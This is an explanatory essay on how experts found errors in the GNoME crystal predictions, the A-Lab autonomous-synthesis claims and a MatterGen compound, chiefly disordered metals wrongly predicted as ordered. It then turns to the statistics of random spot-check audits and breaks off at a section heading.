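# Error Patterns and the Expert Detection of Flawed AI Materials Predictions

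## The two disputes and the question they raise

Computational materials discovery uses calculation to search for solid compounds that nobody has yet made. The field's main record of measured crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), holds about 200,000 entries. It grows slowly because a chemist has to make each new compound and then identify it by measurement. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers describing systems that were meant to speed up both choosing compounds and making them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported about 381,000 new stable crystals predicted by GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a Google DeepMind system. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory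 in Berkeley, and credited it with making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

Chemists objected to the A-Lab claim on social media almost at once, as Dairaghi recounts in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, and by April 2024 experimentalists had published detailed critiques of both projects. The critics repeatedly found the same few mistakes. The main one was that the computed structures put two very similar metals in separate places in the crystal, when in a real sample they would probably be mixed. Some of the "new" compounds were also already in the literature. Such repetition clearly makes mistakes easier to find, but it is less clear whether the critics needed it, or how well they would do at checking a more capable system whose mistakes had nothing in common.

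### Two metals on one site

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Crystallographers describe it by its unit cell, which is the smallest convenient repeating block, and by the positions in that block, called sites, and the element at each one. In magnesium oxide (MgO), for example, the cell is a cube with four metal sites, one at the corners and three at the centres of the faces, and oxygen atoms fill the gaps. Nickel oxide (NiO) has the same structure and a cell of almost the same size, with a cube edge of 4.172 ångströms compared with 4.214 in MgO.

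Suppose a chemist heats three parts of MgO with one part of NiO, which gives the overall formula Mg₃NiO₄. The nickel atoms might all settle on the corners of the unit cell and leave the faces to magnesium, giving an ordered structure in which every site holds one definite element. Or the nickel atoms might scatter over the metal sites at random, giving compositional disorder, in which any given metal site has a three-quarters probability of holding magnesium and a one-quarter probability of holding nickel. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, note that MgO and NiO mix in this disordered way in any proportion, and that chemists have studied the mixtures for years. Disorder is not rare in other materials either. A survey in *Machine Learning for compositional disorder* (2021) found sites with fractional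 occupancy in about 31% of the entries in the Crystallography Open Database, a public collection of crystal structures.

The standard way to predict which compounds form is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy. A DFT calculation needs a definite element on every site, so it can't take as input a site that is, on average, three-quarters magnesium. Some approximations for random mixtures use averaged "virtual" atoms and others use larger cells, but they take more computation or work less well. Leeman and colleagues know of none in use at the Materials Project, the open database of computed crystals from which the A-Lab drew its targets. The Materials Project's entry for Mg₃NiO₄ is the ordered version.

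The calculation also applies to absolute zero. In a hot furnace, entropy favours the randomly mixed crystal. For a fully random three-to-one mixture, the entropy per metal site is −k(¾ ln ¾ + ¼ ln ¼), or about 0.56k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this lowers the mixed crystal's free energy by roughly 31 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, so the ordered version is more stable only if its energy is lower by more than that. This is a large difference by the field's standards. GNoME's final networks predicted energies to within about 11 meV per atom, and the A-Lab accepted targets up to 10 meV per atom above the threshold of stability.

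That threshold is the convex hull. At absolute zero, ordered Mg₃NiO₄ is stable against its two ingredients if its energy is less than three times that of MgO plus that of NiO. To be stable overall, it must also have a lower energy than every other combination of phases with the same overall composition. The hull is like a string stretched underneath the points on a plot of each phase's energy per atom against its composition. The string touches only phases for which no mixture has a lower energy, and a compound above it can release energy by decomposing into phases on it. "On the hull" therefore means stable against the other phases in the database. The Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds, so an ordered Mg₃NiO₄ can be on the hull even though the furnace produces the disordered magnesium–nickel oxide.

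X-ray diffraction (XRD) can often show which of the two has formed. X-rays scattered by regularly spaced planes of atoms reinforce one another at particular angles, producing peaks that depend on the spacing of the planes and the elements in them. Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ has a peak near 21.1° that the random version lacks. Other pairs of metals are harder to tell apart. X-rays scatter from electrons, and chromium and iron have similar numbers of them (24 and 26), so ordered and random arrangements of these metals give nearly the same pattern. Analysts therefore use Rietveld refinement, adjusting a structural model until its computed pattern matches the whole measured one. A good match does not prove the model right, because another model may match equally well, and Leeman and colleagues insist on fitting both the ordered and the disordered model whenever two metals could plausibly mix.

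### How GNoME and the A-Lab worked

GNoME generated its candidates in two ways. Most of the work started from known crystals and swapped one element for another, using probabilities derived from known compounds of how readily one ion replaces another. Merchant and colleagues loosened those probabilities to reach less familiar compositions, and they added partial substitution, in which only some atoms of an element are replaced. Their motivating example was double perovskites, oxides with the formula A₂BB′O₆ in which two different metals share the B sites. Partial substitution can produce this formula from A₂B₂O₆, which full substitution never does. The other method started from a chemical formula alone. If a neural network predicted that the formula was promising, a program built 100 random starting structures for it and let the atoms relax.

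Substitution alone produced more than a billion candidates. Ten neural networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the spread of their estimates served as a measure of uncertainty. DFT then computed the energies of the candidates that passed this screening, and the results were added to the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the hit rate, the share of DFT-tested candidates that came out stable, rose from under 6% to above 80% for candidates with a full structure. About 2.2 million structures fell below the old hull, but because they also compete with one another, only about 381,000 remained on the new one.

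This procedure never compared an ordered structure with its random counterpart, and partial substitution tends to produce structures for which that comparison matters. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 crystals, about 61%, to a partial substitution somewhere in their ancestry. Many of these may be sound, since some double perovskites do order. Others pair very similar metals, such as terbium and samarium, whose ions carry the same charge and have radii of 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms. GNoME's structure for TbSmSeO₂ has the two on separate sites, and *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) singles it out as a prediction that experiment is very unlikely to confirm. Pairs that might mix are common. In a subset of 45,195 GNoME structures, *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) counted 39,067 with at least two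 metals whose atomic radii differ by less than 15%, a traditional rule of thumb for mixing. The rule is loose, and meeting it shows only that disorder is possible.

GNoME's mistakes were mistakes of prediction. DFT may well have computed the energy of ordered TbSmSeO₂ correctly, but the mistake was to assume that this ordered structure would be the one to form. GNoME's predictions also reach other researchers, who commonly take their own candidates from public databases. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it would give 380,000 of the predictions to one such database, the Materials Project. GNoME also had real successes, with 736 of its structures matching crystals that laboratories had made independently.

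The A-Lab tried to make predicted materials and measured the results. Its targets were Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning absent from the ICSD, that lay within 10 meV per atom of the hull. The group cross-checked them against DeepMind's data and removed compounds that were toxic, very rare or unstable in air. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and ran an eight-minute XRD scan. A neural network matched the scan against simulated patterns of known phases and the target, and an automated Rietveld refinement followed. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another algorithm chose a new recipe. The robots tried 353 recipes in all.

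The A-Lab could go wrong in the same way as GNoME, by targeting an ordered structure that does not form, and errors could also arise in interpreting the scan. One of its claimed successes was Mg₃NiO₄, obtained after people intervened to regrind and reheat the sample. Leeman and colleagues found no peak near 21.1° in the published pattern, and the cell edge, 4.203 ångströms, matched the value expected for a random three-to-one mixture. Szymanski and colleagues counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success, arguing that the databases can only represent ordered structures. The dispute is therefore partly about what was predicted.

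A known compound can also look new because of a record-keeping error. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, found that YSnCu is in the ICSD although the Materials Project labels it "theoretical".

The two disputes ended differently. Cheetham and Seshadri's critique concerns GNoME's computed list, not the A-Lab's experiments, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explicitly states. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues stood by 36 compounds and explained that by "new" they had meant new to the platform.

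### The argument

One can argue from these disputes that expert checking worked in 2024 for a reason that will not last. The argument depends on the difference between a patterned error, which recurs across many predictions that share a recognisable feature, and an idiosyncratic error, which shares no recognisable feature with the other mistakes in the same output. The steps of the argument follow, each with the relevant evidence.

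1. The mistakes in the two projects recurred. The critiques bear on this directly, and so do computer searches of whole databases for the features that the critics described.
2. Because the mistakes recurred, a few experts could infer a general fault from a few cases. Here the evidence is the record of what the critics looked at and in what order, together with the theory of sampling.
3. Better systems will lose the recurrent faults. Comparisons of older and newer materials models test this, as do laboratory attempts to make predicted compounds.
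4. The errors that remain will be idiosyncratic. Experiments on whether language models' errors grow more alike or more scattered offer evidence at one remove.
5. Spot checks will then miss them. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, and partly of how well people and software do against errors of no familiar type.

Step 2 is a much stronger claim than step 1, because the critics who found recurrent mistakes might also have found scattered ones. Step 4 does not follow from step 3 either, because removing a conspicuous pattern may only expose a fainter one. Whether step 5 holds depends on the kind of check. A pattern-based check looks for a known type of error or a feature that accompanies it, such as two rare-earth metals on separate sites, so it cannot target idiosyncratic errors. A random audit, which fully verifies randomly chosen predictions, does not rely on a pattern.

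### What "systematic" can mean

Leeman and colleagues describe "systematic issues" in the A-Lab's analysis of its diffraction patterns. "Systematic" can refer to any of three properties. An error may be patterned across items, in the sense above. It may be repeatable, meaning that the same model makes it again when given the same input. Or it may be shared, meaning that different models, or a model and its checker, make it on the same item.

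An error can be repeatable without being shared, as a compound of scandium, palladium and gold, ScPd₂Au, shows. Di Gianluca and colleagues list energies from up to three databases for each of the 34 compounds they tried to make. The Open Quantum Materials Database puts ScPd₂Au 6.4 meV per atom above the hull of the other compositions, and the Alexandria database puts it 4.7 below. The Materials Project puts it 2,078 above, though none of its other values in the list exceeds about 33. The cause may be a failed calculation or an absurd starting structure, but either way anyone who repeats the query will get the same number. Nothing else in the list resembles this error, and comparing the three databases is enough to reveal it, without any chemical insight.

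The A-Lab's failure to make YbMoO₄ is the opposite case. Szymanski and colleagues traced it to a poor ytterbium pseudopotential (a simplified stand-in for an atom's inner electrons) that made the well-known oxide Yb₂O₃ look less stable than it is. The same settings will reproduce the error every time. The error is probably patterned too, because Yb₂O₃ competes with other ytterbium oxides, which will then look too stable beside it. DeepMind's data probably shared the error, because Merchant and colleagues followed the Materials Project's settings and used newer pseudopotentials only for lithium, sodium, magnesium, germanium and gallium. If so, the A-Lab's cross-check against that data could not have caught it. The spread among GNoME's ten networks has a similar limit. All ten learned from ordered structures, so their agreement is not evidence that a crystal will order.

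Errors can also be patterned without being repeatable. A generator that draws structures at random might put terbium and samarium on separate sites in a third of its draws. A second run on the same request may well give a different result, but over a thousand requests the separated pairs would be hard to overlook.

Sometimes nobody yet knows whether an error is part of a pattern. Chemists have made the oxide LaMnO₃ many times, but DFT places it 120 meV per atom above the hull. Szymanski and colleagues offer three possible causes: a distortion around the manganese atoms, a departure from the ideal composition, and the treatment of certain electron states in lanthanum. Each would produce errors in a different set of other compounds, so the LaMnO₃ error may be part of a pattern even though it looks idiosyncratic while the cause is unknown.

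The five-step argument covers only patterns across items. A system with idiosyncratic errors might still make the same ones on every run, and a second system trained on the same data might make them too. In that case, neither rerunning the first system nor comparing it with the second would reveal the errors.

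## How the critics found the mistakes

The A-Lab's critics had the measured diffraction patterns that Szymanski and colleagues had published for the compounds they claimed to have made, while GNoME's critics had only a list of computed structures. The two groups could therefore check different things, and they depended to different degrees on the same mistakes recurring.

### Refitting the A-Lab's diffraction patterns

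Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds that the A-Lab paper reported as made. The patterns were published as plots rather than numerical data, so they had to trace them with digitising software. The software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measured data, so they recovered the data by adding each fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and data. Then they ran their own Rietveld refinements in GSAS-II, the program that the A-Lab had used. They acknowledge that the recovered data are poorer than the originals and that others might improve on their fits.

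The critics' rule was to try known substances before accepting a new one. If a chemist heats three ingredients, the product may contain leftovers of any of them, known compounds of any two, or another known compound of all three. There is reason to think something new has formed only when none of these explains the pattern. When the critics compared ordered and disordered models, they looked mainly for peaks that should appear in only one of them. If a peak expected from the ordered model is missing, its absence can rule out the ordering, even if the peak is so small that leaving it out hardly changes the overall quality of the fit.

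The A-Lab's automated refinement made no comparison of this kind. The supplement by Szymanski and colleagues describes a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. It could adjust the sample's position, the unit cell's dimensions, the size and strain of the crystal grains, and the share of each phase. It could not move metals between sites, so an ordered input stayed ordered regardless of fit. The group trained the agent on eight patterns, all from the lithium manganese oxide Li₂MnO₃, and evaluated it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide.

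Of the 43 compounds, 36 were full successes by the A-Lab's standard, meaning the target made up more than half of the sample by weight. The other seven were partial successes. Leeman and colleagues recorded four types of error for the 36 full successes, and one compound could have several.

| Type of error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it proves nothing, often because it misses strong peaks | 18 |
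| The structure used in the fit is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
| The prediction has ordered metals, but the data give no evidence of order and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but was already in the literature | 3 |

They concluded from the third row that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ received no mark, and even that matches crocobelonite, a mineral described in 2023.

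The rows overlap, but if each compound is counted once, the 36 consist of 24 with unsupported ordering, three that were already known, eight with poor fits but neither of those faults, and CaFe₂P₂O₉. No common chemical mistake connects the eight, so they help show whether experts need a recurring error to find flaws. In NaMnFe(PO₄)₂, for instance, the predicted structure was related to the mineral olivine, but the measured pattern looked more like alluaudite, a different family of phosphates. In KBaPrWO₆, the prediction had ordering on two kinds of site at once, an arrangement the critics had never seen, and the fit left clear peaks unexplained. Anyone trained to read a refinement plot can see that a strong peak is missing from the model, whether or not other samples have the same problem.

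A poor fit shows that a claim lacks support, but it doesn't identify the sample. Leeman and colleagues published their own refinements for 11 of the 43 compounds. For the others, they relied on the A-Lab's plots and structure files, preliminary matches to ICSD entries, or chemical arguments. They left it to the A-Lab group to prove its claims.

### One compound worked through

The target Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ is the clearest example of the method. It is a spinel, one of a family of oxides with the general formula AB₂O₄, in which each A metal has four oxygen neighbours and each B metal has six. Zinc fills the A sites, and nickel and antimony fill the B sites in a ratio of two to one. In the Materials Project's ordered structure, nickel and antimony occupy separate B sites. Antimony has 51 electrons and nickel 28, so X-ray diffraction can easily distinguish them, and the ordered structure should give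 a very strong peak at 17.9°. If the two metals are mixed randomly across the B sites, this peak is much weaker.

Leeman and colleagues first compared the Materials Project's structure with the file in the A-Lab's supplement. The two had the same symmetry, but nickel and antimony shared sites in the supplement's file, so the A-Lab group had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. The measured pattern also lacked the strong peak at 17.9°. The critics then found that Gama and colleagues had studied this series of spinels in 2003, including the target's exact composition, and had reported that nickel and antimony were disordered.

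When the critics refined the pattern themselves, a known zinc–nickel–antimony spinel accounted for the main phase, and they needed two known impurities, NiSb₂O₆ and NiO, to match every peak. Spinels with different nickel contents fitted about equally well, so the product's exact composition remains uncertain. The predicted order is absent whichever composition is correct. Szymanski and colleagues now cite a 2006 neutron-diffraction study in which nickel and antimony also share sites at this composition.

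None of these steps needed a second example. A chemist who received only this sample, with the prediction and access to the ICSD, could have reached the same conclusion. (The compound was one of the seven partial successes, so it is not even among the 24.)

The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ also left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious ones with four known phases. Two were unreacted ingredients, tin dioxide and zirconium dioxide. The third was barium stannate, at 44% of the sample by weight. The fourth, at 21%, was a known disordered perovskite, which has the target's composition but with tin and zirconium mixed. If this refinement is right, the sample would miss the A-Lab's 50% threshold even if the disordered version counted as the target.

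### Where the pattern carried the argument

For other compounds, at least ten of the 24 by the critics' own descriptions, the diffraction data could not show whether the structure was ordered or disordered. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ has chromium and iron on the same kind of site, and X-rays barely distinguish the two elements. Three lead–antimony oxides combine antimony with tin, indium or hafnium, and Leeman and colleagues expect ordering to be very hard to detect in these too. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering should add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans start at 10°.

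The critics argue from parsimony in these cases. A disordered compound of the same or nearly the same composition is known, and nobody has shown evidence of the ordered one, so the known compound is the better explanation. This argument fairly places the burden of proof on whoever claims a discovery. It is weaker as evidence of an error, because it relies on how such pairs of metals usually behave and on how often the same prediction had failed elsewhere in the set.

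A critic who relies on what usually happens, without looking up the particular compound, could wrongly report an error. Leeman and colleagues include KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ in the 24 and think it likely that the A-Lab made a disordered version. But Szymanski and colleagues cite 1991 work on a compound with almost exactly this composition, where X-ray and neutron diffraction together suggested that sodium and potassium were mostly or completely ordered. The compound would still not be new, but the predicted order may be at least partly real.

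The identity of a known phase can also remain in doubt. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, the critics fitted the pattern with a chromium-free phosphate, K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃, plus chromium oxide. The A-Lab group's supplement instead points to a chromium-containing phosphate, reported in 2002, in which titanium and chromium mix. Both phosphates are in the literature, but the two readings differ on whether the A-Lab made the target composition.

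In the A-Lab case, the critics found the pattern mostly by examining every claimed compound, 24 of which had the same fault. Once they had noticed it, they used it to choose which rival model to try first and to support their judgement where the data were ambiguous. It also led them to suspect the same fault in GNoME after looking at only a small fraction of its predictions, although they said this needed more work to confirm.

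### The A-Lab group's answer

In its first response, which Leeman and colleagues quote from a news report in *Nature*, the group conceded that the A-Lab's work did not match human standards. It maintained that the system could rapidly prove that a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve the synthesis and study the material. The critics rejected this too, arguing that in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data could equally mean that the predicted material had not formed.

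Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally answered the critics in a correction in January 2026. Their 2023 article was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but "inorganic" has since replaced "novel". They acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the original claims, which they now limit to materials new to the platform. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right in 36 of its 40 reported successes and that X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis after publication.

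The numbers in the dispute are easy to confuse, particularly because 36 occurs twice with different meanings.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Compounds that the A-Lab originally claimed to have made without human help |
| 43 of 58 | The same 41, plus Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which needed further heating by people |
| 36 of 43 | Compounds in Leeman and colleagues' error count, after they set aside seven partial successes |
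| 40 of 57 | The original 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the A-Lab group removed because its training data had included the compound by mistake |
| 36 of 57 | The 40 without the four inconclusive compounds |

The two groups also apply different standards. Szymanski and colleagues accept partly disordered versions of their targets, while Leeman and colleagues do not, because order affects properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. The 36 upheld compounds have therefore not all been confirmed as ordered. The groups still disagree about some measurements too, since half of the fits the critics counted looked meaningless to them. The re-analysis deserves some weight on that point because the A-Lab group did not have to reconstruct its data from plots and outside reviewers examined the result, although the group was checking its own original claim.

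Little disagreement remains about novelty. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier literature on targets or closely related materials, and often notes that two metals share a site. It still lists as made 38 of the 44 targets with such a reference and 4 of the 13 without one. Those 42 compounds include two that needed human help and four whose results were inconclusive. One would expect this split if the robots were largely remaking known phases, but also if chemists had made the easier compounds first, so it can't show which explanation applies to any particular sample.

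For the literature search behind that table, the critics had to search by more than the formula, because the same material can be described in different ways, but they did not need to recognize a pattern of errors. The ICSD, for example, lists the target Hf₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ as Pb₂(HfSb)O₆.₅, with half as many atoms in the formula and the metals in a different order. The platform counted a material as new if it was absent from the ICSD, and that test was too narrow to catch such cases.

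### Reading GNoME's list

Cheetham and Seshadri had no experimental data to refit, because nobody had made the compounds they were checking. They started with GNoME Explorer, a collection of 2,047 predictions with full structural details on the Materials Project's website, and checked the first 250 for obvious faults. Because that sample was selective, they then drew ten compounds at random from the complete list, which had 384,870 entries in the version they used. Finally, they counted the symmetries of every entry.

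The fault Cheetham and Seshadri emphasise most is that the predictions put metals on separate sites when those metals would almost certainly mix. TbSmSeO₂, which separates terbium and samarium, was one of many cases. DyHo₂Rh₉ does the same with dysprosium and holmium, and TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ with three rare-earth metals. In each case, Cheetham and Seshadri recognised a known structure type by treating the rare earths as a single element. The last formula becomes Ln₁₂Co₄, or Ln₃Co, where Ln stands for any rare earth, and chemists have made compounds of that type with most of the rare earths.

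A second complaint is that some predictions are trivial variants of known compounds. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, an arsenate, has nearly the same cell shape and size as the phosphate K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, and arsenates often share the structures of phosphates. The third is that many of the predicted compounds contain scarce radioactive elements. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium or plutonium, together nearly 11% of the total. A ton of uranium in ore yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived actinium isotope, so a new actinium compound has little practical use.

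Of the three recurring faults, only the unlikely ordering of metals is a mistake about what a chemist would get from the furnace. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ and an actinium phosphite may well form exactly as predicted, but the critics object that such compounds are not very novel or not useful. Much of the critique therefore concerns Merchant and colleagues' claim to have expanded the stable materials known to humanity tenfold, and Cheetham and Seshadri would not call a compound a material until someone has shown a use for it.

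The critics also found at least one prediction, TbSmF₃₀, that looks wrong enough for a chemist to reject it immediately, without having seen the others. It has far more fluorine than the two metals can bind at their normal charges. The extra atoms form F₂ molecules in the crystal, some isolated and others linking the metal-containing units, and the critics know of no fluoride with either feature. This error may also be part of a pattern, since they mention other compounds with a large excess of negative ions and suspect that the energy calculations handle gases such as fluorine badly.

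Cheetham and Seshadri found a matching structure in the ICSD for all ten of the randomly chosen compounds, though only one match had the same symmetry as the prediction. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ was the hardest to match. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table, so the critics assumed that the two would share sites, and they expected niobium to share those sites too. Treating all three metals as zirconium leaves a compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen. An ICSD search for those elements found Zr₄Ir₂N, a known cubic crystal whose unit cell has four times the volume of the predicted one. The predicted cell has angles of 59.7°, and at exactly 60° it would be another way of describing a cubic lattice, which explains the factor of four. The predicted compound is therefore probably the known one with some hafnium and niobium on the zirconium sites.

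The symmetry count let the critics check the whole list without examining each entry. A crystal's space group is the set of operations, such as rotations and reflections, that leave the crystal unchanged. If two similar metals share a type of site at random, an operation that moves one such site onto another leaves the average structure the same. If each metal has its own site instead, that operation would put one metal where the other should be, so the symmetry is lower. A list with many artificially ordered structures should therefore have too many structures of low symmetry.

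Cheetham and Seshadri found that the two most common space groups in the ICSD each account for about 8% of its structures, but for only 1.56% and 0.7% of GNoME's. The four most common in GNoME's list make up about a third of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. Among the 24 most common space groups in the ICSD, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. This difference strongly suggests a widespread fault, but it doesn't show which entries have it, since some real crystals do have low symmetry. Other researchers later estimated disorder across GNoME's predictions one structure at a time.

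The recurring pattern mattered more here than in the A-Lab case. Cheetham and Seshadri could doubt TbSmSeO₂ using only their general knowledge of rare earths and the known structure of La₂SeO₂. But they could draw conclusions about the hundreds of thousands of other entries only because the fault recurred and affected the symmetry in a way they could count. If GNoME's mistakes had been unrelated, they could still have rejected individual compounds, but the symmetry counts would probably have looked normal. They say that comparing almost 400,000 predictions with the literature by hand is impractical.

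Leeman and colleagues report how DeepMind's researchers responded to the complaint that some predicted compounds were already known. The researchers said they had used a 2021 snapshot of the ICSD, so their training data left out later discoveries, and they regarded it as a success when chemists had since made something that GNoME predicted. Leeman and colleagues rightly agree, because independent confirmation of a prediction is good evidence for the method. However, this does not address the problem of metals that should mix, and the GNoME paper never mentions compositional disorder. Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some truly novel compounds, although they had not yet found a striking one.

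### A compound from the training data

The third case involves a single compound. MatterGen is a generative model from Microsoft that proposes new crystal structures. As a proof of concept, its developers used it to predict TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and a laboratory synthesis followed. Tantalum and chromium were mixed on the same sites in the product, so the developers wrote its formula as Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, which has the same proportions of elements as the prediction.

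In a seminar talk, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) discussed this example as one of a persistent type of error, in which a known disordered phase is mistaken for a new ordered compound. The published analysis of the same title concludes that the product is identical to Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, which chemists first described in 1971 and which was in MatterGen's training data.

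The first mistake was predicting an ordered structure, and the developers' own experiment had already exposed it by yielding a disordered product. The second was taking that product for a new compound. Someone could have missed this because the two formulas have different ratios of tantalum to chromium. Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, which can also be written TaCrO₄, has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, whereas TaCr₂O₆ has twice as much chromium as tantalum. A program that looked for duplicates by comparing formulas would not have connected them. A chemist might have been suspicious, since tantalum and chromium usually carry charges of +5 and +3 in oxides, which balance the oxygen exactly in TaCrO₄ but fall one short in TaCr₂O₆. That is only a hint, because chromium can take other charges, and identifying the product took a detailed crystallographic analysis.

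The earlier disputes probably made this an obvious compound to check, and the title of the analysis echoes that of Leeman and colleagues' paper. But the evidence came from comparing one sample with one old report. Knowing the mistake was common could suggest what to look for, but it could not establish that this product was TaCrO₄.

### Mistakes outside the record

All three cases are known because someone found a mistake and wrote about it. Mistakes that nobody noticed went unreported, so these cases cannot show what share of errors experts catch. They probably also make errors look more alike than they are, because a repeated fault is more likely to be noticed and makes a better subject for a paper.

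The A-Lab critique was the most complete, since it covered every claimed compound. But neither the critique nor the A-Lab group's later re-analysis of 40 successes by hand included the 15 targets that the A-Lab had listed as failures. If the software had overlooked a target in one of those samples, neither analysis would have found it. The gap is far larger for GNoME. Two chemists read about 260 entries, and they could recognise only what looks wrong in a formula or a structure. They would have missed a structure that looks chemically sensible but has a wrong energy.

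One less conspicuous error concerned the structure of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇. The A-Lab's target had 12H stacking, in which the sequence of layers repeats after twelve. Leeman and colleagues cite Yamamoto and colleagues, who solved the compound's structure and found 6C stacking instead. A reader could not have spotted the error from the formula, and human chemists seem to have made the same assignment earlier. In their corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 2003 report that placed the compound in the 12H family based on powder diffraction, without publishing a pattern or a refinement. A comparison with the literature would therefore have supported the wrong structure, and correcting it took a separate study of this compound.

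## What a spot check can catch when errors cluster and when they scatter

The published critiques can't show how often the same amount of checking would have found no mistakes. Probability theory partly fills this gap by giving the chance of finding at least one mistake for any assumed error rate and number of checks. Unless stated otherwise, the formulas below assume that every check is correct. This is generous for crystals, since chemists still disagree about some of the A-Lab's samples. The formulas also leave out the time and money each check takes, which an auditor needs to know to work out how many they can do.

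### Random audits

Suppose a fraction p of the entries in a long list are wrong. An auditor picks n entries at random and fully verifies each one. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, and the picks are independent, so the probability that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This allows the auditor to pick the same entry twice, but ruling that out makes almost no difference when the list is much longer than the sample.

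GNoME's list has roughly 380,000 predictions. If 1% of a list that long were wrong, it would contain about 3,800 errors, but an auditor who checked 30 entries at random would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of finding at least one.

The formula doesn't depend on where the errors are or what they have in common. The auditor's chance would be 26% whether all 3,800 errors involved the same two metals or no two were alike. The independence in the derivation comes from picking at random, so the result holds even when the errors are closely related.

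Clustering can make a spot check more or less likely to catch errors, depending on how the auditor chooses entries. If the list is sorted by chemical formula and the errors come in runs of 30 neighbours, an auditor who reads 30 consecutive entries has only about a 2% chance of reaching one of those runs, compared with a 26% chance of finding an error if the errors were scattered.

The error rate matters far more to a random audit:

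| Wrong entries out of 380,000 | Error rate | Chance that 30 random checks find one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 38,000 | 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 3,800 | 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 380 | 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

If a better generator cut the error rate from 10% to 1%, 30 random checks would go from almost certainly finding an error to probably finding none, even if the errors were as patterned as before. Some of the difficulty attributed to scattered errors in the five-step argument would therefore come from the errors being rare.

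An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. By convention, the limit is the error rate p at which n checks would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Carter and Woolson (2004) derive in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

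For 30 clean checks, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, so the auditor could not rule out 36,000 errors in the list. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the same point, because some were claiming zero mortality based on their own series of operations. Small samples are useful mainly when the rate being tested is high. In an example from Carter and Woolson, the cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with it and none loses hearing, we can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

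The same reasoning works in reverse when every item in a sample has some property. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten GNoME compounds at random and found a matching known structure for each, though a match is not necessarily an error. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives 74%, so with 95% confidence at least 74% of the nearly 385,000 compounds on the list would have a match by their criteria.

A clean audit of a whole list is much weaker evidence about any one part of it. Suppose a battery researcher cares only about a class of compounds that makes up 5% of the list. Three hundred random checks will include about 15 compounds from that class, and even if all 15 pass, the error rate in the class could still be as high as 18%.

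The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual number of errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. They recommend starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the error rate based on what is already known, and updating it with the data. Priors that supposedly contain no information can give different results. If every error rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally likely at the start, the expected rate after 30 clean checks is 3.1%, or about 11,900 errors. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and the expected rate is then 1.6%, or about 6,100 errors. An auditor who knows that earlier lists were full of doubtful orderings has better information than either prior contains and should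 include it in the prior.

### When the checker makes mistakes

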